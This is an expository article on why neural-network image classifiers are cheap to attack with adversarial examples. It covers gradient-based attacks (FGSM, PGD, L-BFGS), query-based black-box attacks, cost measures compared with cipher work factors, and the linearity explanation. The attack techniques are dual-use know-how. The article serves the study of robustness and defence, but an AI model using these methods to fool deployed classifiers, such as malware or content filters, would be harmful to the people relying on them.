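# Why gradients, smooth loss surfaces and transfer between models make neural networks cheap to attack

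## What is an adversarial example, and how is the cost of finding one measured?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it while its true label stays the same. Usually, the attacker shifts the colour values of a photograph by amounts a person hardly notices, and a neural network that had recognised the picture now misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) suggest that an attacker might want to get a malicious file past a malware detector, get an indecent image past a filter, or make a car misread a road sign, though they doubt that the road sign attack would make much money.

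An attacker can make small changes to an input in an astronomical number of ways, and a change picked at random usually does nothing. Yet attackers find harmful changes in a few steps of calculation. We need a precise definition of what the attacker is looking for, and units for measuring the effort, before we can ask why the search takes so little computation or whether anyone could make it as hard as breaking a cipher.

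### One image and its budget

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one of $k$ labels. For example, the inputs in CIFAR-10, a common benchmark in this research, are 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with 10,000 images reserved for testing (*SORA*, 2026). Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Digital images often store each number in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels, spaced 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that such files discard any detail finer than this spacing.

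Given an image, the network computes a probability for each of the ten labels and outputs the most likely one. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label $y$. The commonly used cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label, so it is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase it.

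The attacker uses the input gradient to choose which way to change the image. The gradient is a list of 3,072 rates, one for each number in the image. Each rate is how fast the loss rises as that number rises and the others stay fixed. If the rate for one pixel's green value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 adds roughly 0.005 to the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also supplies the gradients for training, computes the whole list efficiently.

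The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. Carlini and colleagues define a changed version $x'$ of an input $x$ as an adversarial example if $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $D$ is some measure of distance, and the model misclassifies $x'$. For images, the distance is usually the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. All 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image may therefore change at once, as long as none changes by more than $\epsilon$. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which allows each number to move up or down by eight levels, about 3% of the full range.

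The budget is a proxy for the requirement that the true label stay the same, which no formula can check directly. The right size therefore depends on the images. *SORA* uses 8/255 for most datasets but 3/255 for greyscale tissue images, to avoid distorting them enough to change the true label. Real attackers don't have to stay within such a limit, and Carlini and colleagues call the setting "highly limited". They still defend it, arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

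Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack. Suppose a network gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right, and an attack turns 4,000 of those into errors. Its robust accuracy under that attack is 55%. A better attack may succeed on some of the 5,500 images still classified correctly, so the true robust accuracy could be lower than 55% but not higher. Every published robust accuracy that rests on attacks alone is likewise an upper bound.

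### Blind search and the first way round it

An attacker who knows nothing about the network's interior can simply try changes. If the attacker moves each of the 3,072 numbers either up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, there are $2^{3072}$ candidates, a figure with 925 digits. Allowing every level in between gives up to 17 choices per number and a figure with 3,780 digits.

These are counts of candidates, but the number of guesses a blind attacker should expect to need depends on the fraction of candidates that work. If one in a hundred worked, finding one would take about a hundred guesses on average, however many candidates there were.

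Szegedy and colleagues found evidence that random changes to an image mostly fail to cause errors. They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measured the size of each change as a root mean square over the pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 caused an error on every training image. Random Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused errors on 0% of them, and noise of size 0.3 on 5%. Their simplest linear classifiers misclassified 5% to 18% of images under the weaker noise, but those models already misclassified 7% to 21% of the clean training images, so the noise added almost no errors.

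Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise has essentially no effect much of the time because noise that averages to zero has, on average, no component along any particular direction, including the harmful one. Random trials are also a poor way to learn how rare failures are. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion times, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing even one failure.

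Szegedy and colleagues did not guess. They posed the search as an optimisation problem: for an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ of their choosing, find the smallest change $r$ such that $f(x+r) = l$ and every pixel of $x+r$ stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard in general, so they minimised a substitute,

$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\, l),$$

in which the first term keeps the change small and the second pulls the network's answer towards the wrong label. A search over the constant $c$ set the balance between the two. The minimiser was L-BFGS, a standard numerical method that follows the gradient and uses successive gradients to estimate how the surface curves.

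The attack worked on every sample tested, on all the networks studied. On AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising photographs, the average distortion across 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. The network classified all the published examples as "ostrich". This was the first sign that an attacker does not need to search the space of possible changes. Later attacks also used the gradient but were simpler. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\epsilon$, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the allowed amount of change.

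### Units of cost

Passes through the network are the natural unit for measuring the computation used by a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights. A forward pass evaluates the network on one input, and the backward pass that follows returns the gradient. Each step of a gradient attack takes one of each, so researchers often just count steps, or iterations. For example, *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) uses 20 iterations as the reference amount of computation for attacking an image classifier and reports the computation used by ordinary iterative attacks as a percentage of that.

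Steps are easy to compare across computers but not across networks, because a pass through a large network takes more computation than a pass through a small one. Counting FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on real numbers, accounts for this difference and works for both attacks and defences. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) uses FLOPs to calculate the computation needed for adversarial training, the defence in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated against it. The paper multiplies the FLOPs of one ordinary evaluation by 27 to get those of an adversarial training step, then multiplies by the number of training images.

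Clock time depends on the hardware but gives a sense of scale. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a 100-iteration run of PGD on CIFAR-10 took between 15 minutes and an hour. If such a run covers all 10,000 test images, each image takes about a tenth to a third of a second.

An attacker without the weights has to send inputs to the target and read the answers, so the effort is measured in queries. Each query takes only a forward pass, which the target's owner computes, but the attacker may face a price per query, a rate limit or the risk of being noticed. The number of queries needed is still small. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) tested attacks on a ResNet-18, a common image network, using the 9,498 CIFAR-10 test images that it classified correctly and the usual budget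 of 8/255. The new attack, RIBA, and an older one, Square Attack, both succeeded on every image, with medians of 50 and 67 queries. The averages were about twice as high (107 and 147), so a minority of images took many more queries. The network had no special defence, and attackers who see only the final label need many more queries than those who also see the model's confidence.

The last thing to measure is the analyst's time. A defence with an unusual design may need a custom attack, and someone has to understand the defence and write the code. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2018 study that attacked a batch of newly published defences, in which re-implementing the defences took five times longer than evaluating their security. The main limit was evidently the researchers' time rather than compute, so a count of FLOPs would miss most of the effort.

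### Work factor and cost asymmetry

In computer security, Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines a system's work factor as the effort or time an intruder with specified expertise and resources can expect to spend on penetrating it. A cipher's work factor is the computing power and time needed to break it, which cryptographers usually write as a power of two. The *security strength* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, says that a strength of $S$ bits means a break should take roughly $2^S$ basic operations.

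The standard example is AES-128, a version of the most widely used cipher of its kind. Its secret key has 128 bits, so trying every key takes $2^{128}$ trials, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Nearly thirty years of attempts have barely reduced that number. According to Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, the best attacks on the full cipher improve on exhaustive search by only about two bits, a factor of four.

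A work factor describes the best known attack, so it can fall as soon as someone finds a better one. In Nasr and Carlini's work, a language model found a way to lower the work factor for a weakened AES with seven rounds of scrambling from $2^{99}$ to between $2^{89.3}$ and $2^{91.4}$. The real cipher has ten rounds. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) sees no threat to it and suggests that the model's failure to find anything stronger may be more significant than what it did find.

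The unit matters as much for ciphers as it does for networks. Nasr and Carlini count encryptions, so trying one key counts as 1. *Update on category 1 security*, a post on a NIST forum, cites an estimate of $2^{143}$ for the same exhaustive search because it counts logic gates, and trying one key takes about $2^{15}$ of them. Both counts are correct, but comparing them without converting the units would wrongly suggest a 33,000-fold difference in work.

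A system has a cost asymmetry when attacking it takes vastly more computation than defending it. With AES, the user performs one encryption, while the attacker needs the equivalent of about $2^{126}$. An ordinary image classifier has no such gap. Its owner runs one forward pass per image, and a white-box attacker who takes 20 gradient steps runs 20 forward and 20 backward passes, a ratio in the tens. (The owner also had to train the network once, which can take far more computation than the attack.) A blind attacker would face $2^{3072}$ candidates, far more than the $2^{128}$ keys of AES, but a large search space does not guarantee a large work factor if something in the system points towards the answer.

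### Existing and being found

Whether an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget depends only on the network and the image, but the effort needed to find one also depends on what the attacker knows and which methods people have invented. People discussing robustness often confuse the two, usually when an attack fails and the defender concludes that no adversarial example exists.

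Existence has a definite answer in principle. One could try every permitted change, and Carlini and colleagues note that the worst-case loss within a budget,

$$\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \leq \epsilon} L(f(x'), y),$$

is often computable in that sense and usually intractable in practice. A successful attack settles the matter for one image, since the attacker can show the example. A failed attack settles nothing. Under gradient masking, for example, a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker, and attacks that rely on them fail although the adversarial examples are all still there.

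Only a proof can show that no adversarial example exists within the allowed size of change. Szegedy and colleagues tried a rough method, which bounds how much each layer of a network can amplify a small change to its input. If the product of these bounds is small enough, no change of the allowed size can produce an adversarial example. For AlexNet, the bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11 per layer, and the product across all eight layers was roughly 790,000, far too large to rule out adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large product doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, either. Later proof methods are tighter, but in 2019 Carlini and colleagues found that they were still often intractable for networks of even modest size. Such a proof also covers only the particular images checked.

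Whether an adversarial example exists is a separate question from how much computation it takes to find one, and the same distinction applies to ciphers. A 128-bit AES key is one of $2^{128}$ known candidates, and it protects a message only because finding the right candidate takes too much computation. By the same standard, a network could have adversarial examples close to every image and still be safe, as long as no attacker could find one with a feasible amount of computation.

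## Why does one gradient do the work of a search over every input dimension?

An attacker who wants to raise the loss on an image has to decide, for each number in it, whether to move that number up or down. The obvious method is to test the numbers one at a time: raise one by a small amount $\theta$, run the network again and see how much the loss $J$ has changed. This is the method of finite differences,

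$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{J(x + \theta e_i) - J(x)}{\theta},$$

where adding $\theta e_i$ changes only the $i$-th number. An image of $d$ numbers needs $d + 1$ evaluations, one for the original and one for each number. That makes 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The result is also inexact. As Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a small $\theta$ increases the rounding error and a large one increases the approximation error.

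Backpropagation avoids both problems. It computes all $d$ rates from exact formulas, and this takes only as much computation as a few evaluations, however large $d$ is.

### Working backwards through two layers

Take a small CIFAR-10 network with 100 hidden units, and ignore the bias terms. It computes

$$a = W_1 x, \qquad h = \max(a, 0), \qquad s = W_2 h, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(s), \qquad J = -\ln p_y.$$

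$W_1$ is a $100 \times 3{,}072$ matrix, and $W_2$ is $10 \times 100$. The maximum, known as a ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Softmax turns the ten scores in $s$ into probabilities, and $J$ is the cross-entropy loss for the correct label $y$.

The backward pass computes how fast the loss changes with each intermediate result, starting from the last.

1. **Scores.** The rate for each score is the probability of its label, minus 1 if the label is correct. Call these ten rates $\delta_2$. If the network gives the correct label 70%, its rate is −0.3, so raising that score lowers the loss.
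2. **Hidden units.** Each hidden unit feeds into all ten scores, so its effect on the loss is the sum of ten effects, each a weight times a rate. The product $W_2^\top \delta_2$ gives the sums for all 100 units.
3. **The ReLU.** A unit with a negative input outputs zero, and a tiny change to the input makes no difference. The pass sets the rates of such units to zero and keeps the others. Call the result $\delta_1$.
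4. **Pixels.** Each number in the image feeds into all 100 hidden units, so the same kind of sum gives the input gradient, $\nabla_x J = W_1^\top \delta_1$.

The forward pass takes 307,200 multiplications for $W_1$ and 1,000 for $W_2$. The backward pass uses the same two matrices, transposed, so it takes another 308,200. The total is 616,400, whereas running the network 3,073 times would take about 947 million, roughly 1,500 times as many. On the larger photograph, each pass would take about 49 times as many multiplications, but the two together would still take only twice as many as the forward pass alone.

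One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel because the calculation starts from the loss, and there is only one loss. Starting from a pixel and following its effect forwards to the loss would take a separate calculation for each of the thousands of pixels. Getting the gradients of all ten scores separately would take ten backward passes, one for each score.

### The cheap-gradient principle

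The same method works for any program built from simple operations such as additions, multiplications and exponentials. Gasnikov and colleagues present a 1984 theorem by Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky. If a program computes a number, another program can compute that number and its whole gradient in at most $C$ times as many operations. The constant $C$ depends on which operations count as elementary, not on $d$ or the function. The bound follows from counting the links between each operation and its arguments. The backward pass handles each link once, with a fixed amount of work, and each operation has only a few arguments.

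Published values of $C$ differ because people count different things. Baur and Strassen proved a version of the bound for polynomials in 1983. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states their result as follows: the smallest arithmetic circuit for the gradient is at most 5 times the size of the smallest one for the polynomial. Gasnikov and colleagues give the constant as 3, but they don't count additions or multiplications by constants. For general programs, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) cites Griewank and Walther for a constant that is below 6 and typically 2 to 3.

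The main drawback is memory use, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass (such as the signs of $a$ in step 3), and the computer has to store them or compute them again. Memory limits the training of large networks, but an attacker who works on one image at a time needs much less than a trainer who processes hundreds together.

Computing all $d$ first derivatives of the loss takes an attacker roughly as much computation as computing the loss itself, which is a single number. The second derivatives, which describe how the surface curves, would number 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image, and standard methods for computing all of them take on the order of $d$ passes.

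The principle requires access to the program. If the value comes from a physical measurement or from someone else's software, there are no steps available to work back through. An attacker who can only send queries to a network can't work back through its steps either.

### Does being trainable make a network attackable?

Training uses the same backward pass, but to change the weights. The gradient for the first layer is

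$$\nabla_{W_1} J = \delta_1 x^\top,$$

so the rate for the weight between pixel $i$ and hidden unit $j$ is just the $j$-th entry of $\delta_1$ times the value of the pixel. Training can stop there, since it leaves the image alone. The attacker needs one more matrix product, $W_1^\top \delta_1$. Any software that can train the network can therefore attack it with hardly any changes.

It is tempting to conclude that every trainable network must have useful input gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues came close to this when they wrote that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb". The algebra gives some support. If the rows of $W_1$ are linearly independent, then

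$$\|\nabla_x J\| \;\geq\; \sigma_{\min}\,\|\delta_1\| \;=\; \frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} J\|,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$, the smallest singular value of $W_1$, is the least that multiplying by $W_1^\top$ can stretch a vector. A strong training signal on an image thus forces some input gradient on the same image, unless $\sigma_{\min}$ is tiny.

However, this doesn't prove the general claim, because a defender can round every pixel to a few levels before the first layer. The weights still train normally, since training never has to differentiate the rounding. The attacker does have to differentiate it, and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. This is a form of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that security claims for defences with masked gradients were wrong, so rounding is a counterexample to the general claim but doesn't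 protect the network.

Training relies on gradients computed while the network still makes mistakes, but an attacker usually computes them after training. Once the network assigns the correct label a probability of 99.99%, the entries of $\delta_2$ are at most 0.0001 in size, and at still higher confidence they can round to zero.

An accurate gradient may not be useful over the distance the attacker wants to move. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) notes that analytic gradients give the best direction within an infinitesimal region, whereas methods that compare function values measure the effect of finite changes. A surface with many small ripples could be steep at every point but have no slope that continues across the perturbation budget.

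Some experimental evidence suggests that a network can be trainable without having input gradients that are useful to an attacker. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compared networks trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, with networks trained in the usual way on labelled examples. The reinforcement-learning networks had smaller input gradients, and the attack direction was much less stable from one PGD step to the next. This makes gradient attacks less effective, but it doesn't establish that those networks have fewer adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues' remark is best read as describing a strong tendency that a defender can at least appear to break.

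### How the number of steps depends on dimension

A cheap gradient would be little help if the attacker needed a number of steps that grew with $d$. The standard theory of gradient descent gives a bound in which $d$ does not appear. Let $f = -J$, so that raising the loss means lowering $f$. The function is $L$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\| \leq L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

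If each step moves by $-\nabla f(x_t)/L$, smoothness implies that it lowers $f$ by at least $\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 / 2L$. Let $\Delta$ be the most that $f$ can fall in total. Adding up the reductions over $T$ steps gives

$$\min_{t < T} \|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 \leq \frac{2L\Delta}{T}.$$

Bringing the gradient norm down to a tolerance $\tau$ therefore takes at most $2L\Delta/\tau^2$ steps. Halving $\tau$ quadruples this bound, but adding pixels doesn't change it if $L$ and $\Delta$ stay the same. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* that, in high enough dimension, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor for all such functions, even if it uses randomness and every higher derivative.

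The result needs some adjustment before it applies to an attack. A ReLU network is not $L$-smooth, because its slope jumps wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. The attacker also has to stay within the budget. At the edge of the allowed region the gradient can be large although no permitted move would help, so a small gradient norm is the wrong target. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, use a different measure, the Frank-Wolfe gap:

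$$g(x) = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \,\langle x' - x,\, -\nabla f(x) \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of allowed images, and the gap is the largest improvement that the current slope predicts for any image in that set. Each step of their attack finds the image with the largest predicted improvement and moves part of the way towards it. FGSM is the case where the attack takes one step and goes the whole way. They proved, assuming smoothness, that the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, a rate that again does not explicitly include $d$.

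But the other quantities can also depend on the dimension. For example, the function $f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + \dots + x_d)^2$ has an $L$ of exactly $d$. The meaning of a gradient norm also changes with dimension. If a norm of 0.1 is spread evenly over the input, each partial derivative has size 0.0018 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.00026 for the 224-pixel photograph.

The size of the allowed region also depends on $d$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, opposite corners are $2\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ apart in Euclidean distance. At 8/255, this diameter is about 3.5 for CIFAR-10 and 24 for the photograph. Standard bounds on the Frank-Wolfe gap contain $L$ times the squared diameter, which is 49 times larger for the photograph. Because the gap shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$, guaranteeing the same gap could take $49^2$, or about 2,400, times as many steps. An actual attack may need fewer steps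 than this worst-case bound, but the "dimension-free" formula still depends on $d$ through the diameter.

A more basic problem is that an attack may reach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, while the network still gives the right label. Finding the highest loss anywhere in the region is much harder. Carmon and colleagues cite a classical result that approximately minimising an arbitrary smooth function can take a number of evaluations exponential in $d$, even with access to derivatives.

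The attack can stop as soon as a wrong label has the highest score. It doesn't need to reach a stationary point or the highest loss, and the gradient may still be large when it stops. The convergence theory can't explain why such a small change to the input is usually enough, because that depends on how networks respond to many small changes at once.

### What it costs to do without the gradient

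An attacker who sees only the model's confidence can still avoid testing every pixel. One method draws a random direction $u$, with an independent normally distributed entry for each number in the image, and makes two queries to compute

$$\hat g = \frac{f(x + \mu u) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u.$$

For a small $\mu$, the average of $\hat g$ over many random directions is close to the true gradient. But any single estimate is mostly noise, and its squared length is on average about $d$ times that of the gradient. To keep the noise from cancelling the progress, the attacker must take steps about $d$ times smaller, and so needs about $d$ times as many.

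In the worst case, a method that sees only function values cannot avoid this factor of $d$, even by learning the useful directions once and reusing them. Xia and Yuan (2026) proved in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* that if gradient descent needs on the order of $N = L\Delta/\tau^2$ steps, any such method needs on the order of $dN$ evaluations for some smooth functions. Their proof covers randomised methods and exact function values, but it requires $d$ to be large compared with $N$. *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the factor of $d$ is also unavoidable over a range of accuracies for convex functions, which have no misleading local minima.

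Worst-case functions curve strongly in a great many directions, and a real loss may not. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. A step of size $\alpha$ along $-\hat g$ changes $f$ on average by about

$$-\alpha \|\nabla f\|^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left( \|\nabla f\|^2\, \mathrm{tr}\, H + 2\,\nabla f^\top H\, \nabla f \right).$$

The first term is progress and the second is mainly the damage from noise. That damage depends on the trace of $H$, the sum of the curvatures in all $d$ directions. Noise in a flat direction moves the image without changing the loss. If every direction had the maximum curvature $L$, the trace would be $dL$, which gives the factor $d$. If the trace is only $EL$, $E$ replaces $d$, and researchers call $E$ the effective dimension or effective rank.

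$E$ can be much smaller than the number of input dimensions. *DPZERO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of curvatures that fall off as $L$, $L/2$, $L/3$ and so on. No direction is completely flat, yet $E$ is only about 8.6 for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image and 12.5 for the 150,528 numbers of the larger photograph.

*Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Peng, Tang and Jia, 2026) works out how much of this saving is achievable. When a single matrix with a trace of at most $EL$ bounds the curvature, random directions reduce the number of evaluations from order $dN$ to order $EN$, which is the best possible order as long as $EN$ is at most $d$. Deterministic methods lose much of this benefit because they need about $d$ evaluations to discover each new direction that matters. In part of that range, they still need order $dN$ evaluations.

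*A Dimension-Insensitive Algorithm for Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Liu and Yang, 2021) reduces the dependence on $d$ to a logarithm for convex problems whose solutions have entries with a small sum of absolute values, $R$. The result seems a poor match for ordinary image attacks because the bound contains roughly the cube of $R$. An adversarial change that moves all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 has an $R$ of about 96, and its cube is nearly 900,000, far more than the factor of 3,072 that the method is supposed to remove. The method would better suit attacks that alter only a few pixels.

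It is less certain whether image classifiers have a low effective dimension with respect to their input pixels. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) offers low effective dimension as an explanation for why a few hundred steps without gradients can produce an adversarial image. It shows rapidly falling curvatures for a three-layer network, but with respect to the weights, whereas an attacker changes the pixels. The effective rank also takes a lot of computation to find, as *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) points out, so an attacker would rarely know it in advance.

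In practice, estimating the gradient one pixel at a time takes as many queries as the theory suggests. Chen and colleagues estimate that attacking a 299 by 299 colour image this way could take hundreds of thousands of queries, so a query limit could easily prevent the attack. Yet the RIBA attack needs a median of 50 queries on CIFAR-10, less than 2% of what finite differences would need for a single gradient. An attack that only has to change the label can succeed long before it has enough information to reconstruct the gradient.

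## Why do many tiny changes to an input add up to a wrong answer?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions, in which thousands of tiny input changes can all shift the output in the same direction. Early explanations had instead attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

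### The best change to a linear score

Take a classifier that multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in an image by a weight and adds up the results. It chooses one label if this score, $w \cdot x$, is positive and another if it is negative. An attacker who adds a change $\eta$ to the image gets

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i \eta_i.$$

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score and may move each number by at most $\epsilon$. Each term in the sum involves only one number, so the attacker can choose every $\eta_i$ separately. The best choice is $+\epsilon$ where the weight is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative, since either way the term contributes $\epsilon |w_i|$. In symbols, the best change is $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and it raises the score by

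$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the $\ell_1$ norm, is the sum of the sizes of the weights. (A number that is already at 0 or 1 can move only one way, so the rise on a real image may be smaller.)

With a linear score, an attacker on CIFAR-10 never has to compare the $2^{3072}$ candidates, because 3,072 independent choices give the best one.

Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker can change each input number by up to 8/255. If every change is as large as allowed and has the same sign as its weight, each one adds about 0.00031 to the score, and all 3,072 together add about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $0.00031 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.017. The first shift is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, about 55, where $d = 3072$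 is the input dimension.

Suppose the classifier turns a score $s$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, as logistic regression does. An image with a score of 0.9 has a 71% probability of the correct label. Lowering the score by 0.96 reduces that to 49%, which flips the label. A typical change with random signs moves the probability by less than half a percentage point. Repeated guessing doesn't help much, because the chance that random signs produce even half of the 0.96 shift is below one in $10^{166}$.

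A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many numbers as one of 32 by 32. If the weights stay the same size, the best change shifts the score by about 47 and a random change shifts it by about 0.12, so the best change has 388 times the effect. A shift of 47 would overturn almost any prediction, although real networks for larger images usually start with smaller weights, which make the shift smaller.

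### The fast gradient sign method

The loss of a neural network is not linear in the image, but over a short enough distance it is close to linear:

$$J(x + \eta) \approx J(x) + \nabla_x J \cdot \eta.$$

The last term has the same form as before, with the input gradient in place of the weights. The best change is therefore

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J),$$

and the predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon \|\nabla_x J\|_1$. This single step is FGSM.

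Taking the sign of the gradient discards the size of each entry, so a pixel that hardly affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly. The extra change uses none of the budget, because the $\ell_\infty$ norm limits each pixel separately. If the budget instead limited the Euclidean length of the whole change, the attacker would move the input along the gradient itself, and the predicted rise in loss would be $\epsilon$ times the gradient's Euclidean length.

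For logistic regression, FGSM finds exactly the change within the budget that increases the loss most, because the loss depends on the image only through a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to work on deep networks too, because designers deliberately choose components, such as ReLUs, that behave linearly and are easy to train. They checked this by moving an image of a digit along the FGSM direction and plotting a trained network's ten class scores. The scores followed connected straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of $\epsilon$.

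Their original experiments, from 2014, used small models by today's standards:

| Model | Test images | $\epsilon$ | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear scores) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
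| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so maxout networks are made of linear pieces. The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of unchanged digits.

The change allowed to each MNIST pixel is eight times 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them after the change. The CIFAR-10 figure refers to rescaled pixel values, so it is not directly comparable with 8/255. They also tested GoogLeNet, a large network for recognising photographs, with a much smaller change of 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image, but they showed only one picture.

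The RBF network is the least linear model in the table. Its units respond only to inputs near a stored point. Its confidence averaged 60.6% on clean images but was far lower when it made mistakes. This fits the linear explanation, but the network was also a weak classifier. The researchers also tried deeper models with enough of this kind of nonlinearity to resist attack, but these had high error even on their training data.

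Another experiment tested whether training with random noise could help a network resist attack. A maxout network trained on digits with $\pm 0.25$ added at random to each pixel had an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly between those two values had an error rate of 90.4%. Both are close to the 89.4% for the network trained without noise, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel.

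### How the effect grows with image size

If the weights have average size $m$, the best change shifts a linear score by $\epsilon m d$. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the shift can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) corrected this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, because $m$ usually shrinks as $d$ grows. Before training, software usually sets the weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, so that signals don't grow or fade as they pass through the layers. The size of a typical first-layer weight is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the $\ell_1$ norm, $md$, grows as $d \times 1/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$.

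In the earlier example, the weights for the photograph should therefore be seven times smaller than those for the CIFAR-10 image. The best change then shifts the photograph's score by 6.7 instead of 47, which is still seven times the shift of 0.96 on the CIFAR-10 image. A random change typically shifts the score by 0.017 on both images.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds for deep ReLU networks at initialisation. A pixel's effect on an output score is a sum over all paths from the pixel to the score, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Weights into a unit with $n$ inputs have variance $2/n$, and the ReLUs block about half of the signals, so each layer multiplies the expected square of a path's contribution by $1/n$. Wider layers make each path weaker but also create more paths. These two effects cancel, so the expected squared effect of each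 pixel is $1/d$, whatever the network's depth or layer widths. Each entry of the gradient is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, and the $\ell_1$ norm again grows as $\sqrt{d}$.

The proof covers fully connected and convolutional networks, but not residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. It also assumes that whether a ReLU blocks a signal is independent of the weights, which is only approximately true at initialisation and stops being true during training.

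To see what happens after training, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters on each size. Image size did not affect accuracy on clean images, but the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and the networks became more vulnerable.

Adversarial training with PGD weakened this growth, and a large enough training budget eliminated it. Accuracy barely changed at first, but began to fall around when the growth had nearly disappeared. On a 12-class set of real photographs, adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at 256 pixels a side than on shrunken copies, so shrinking the images would have been a worse defence.

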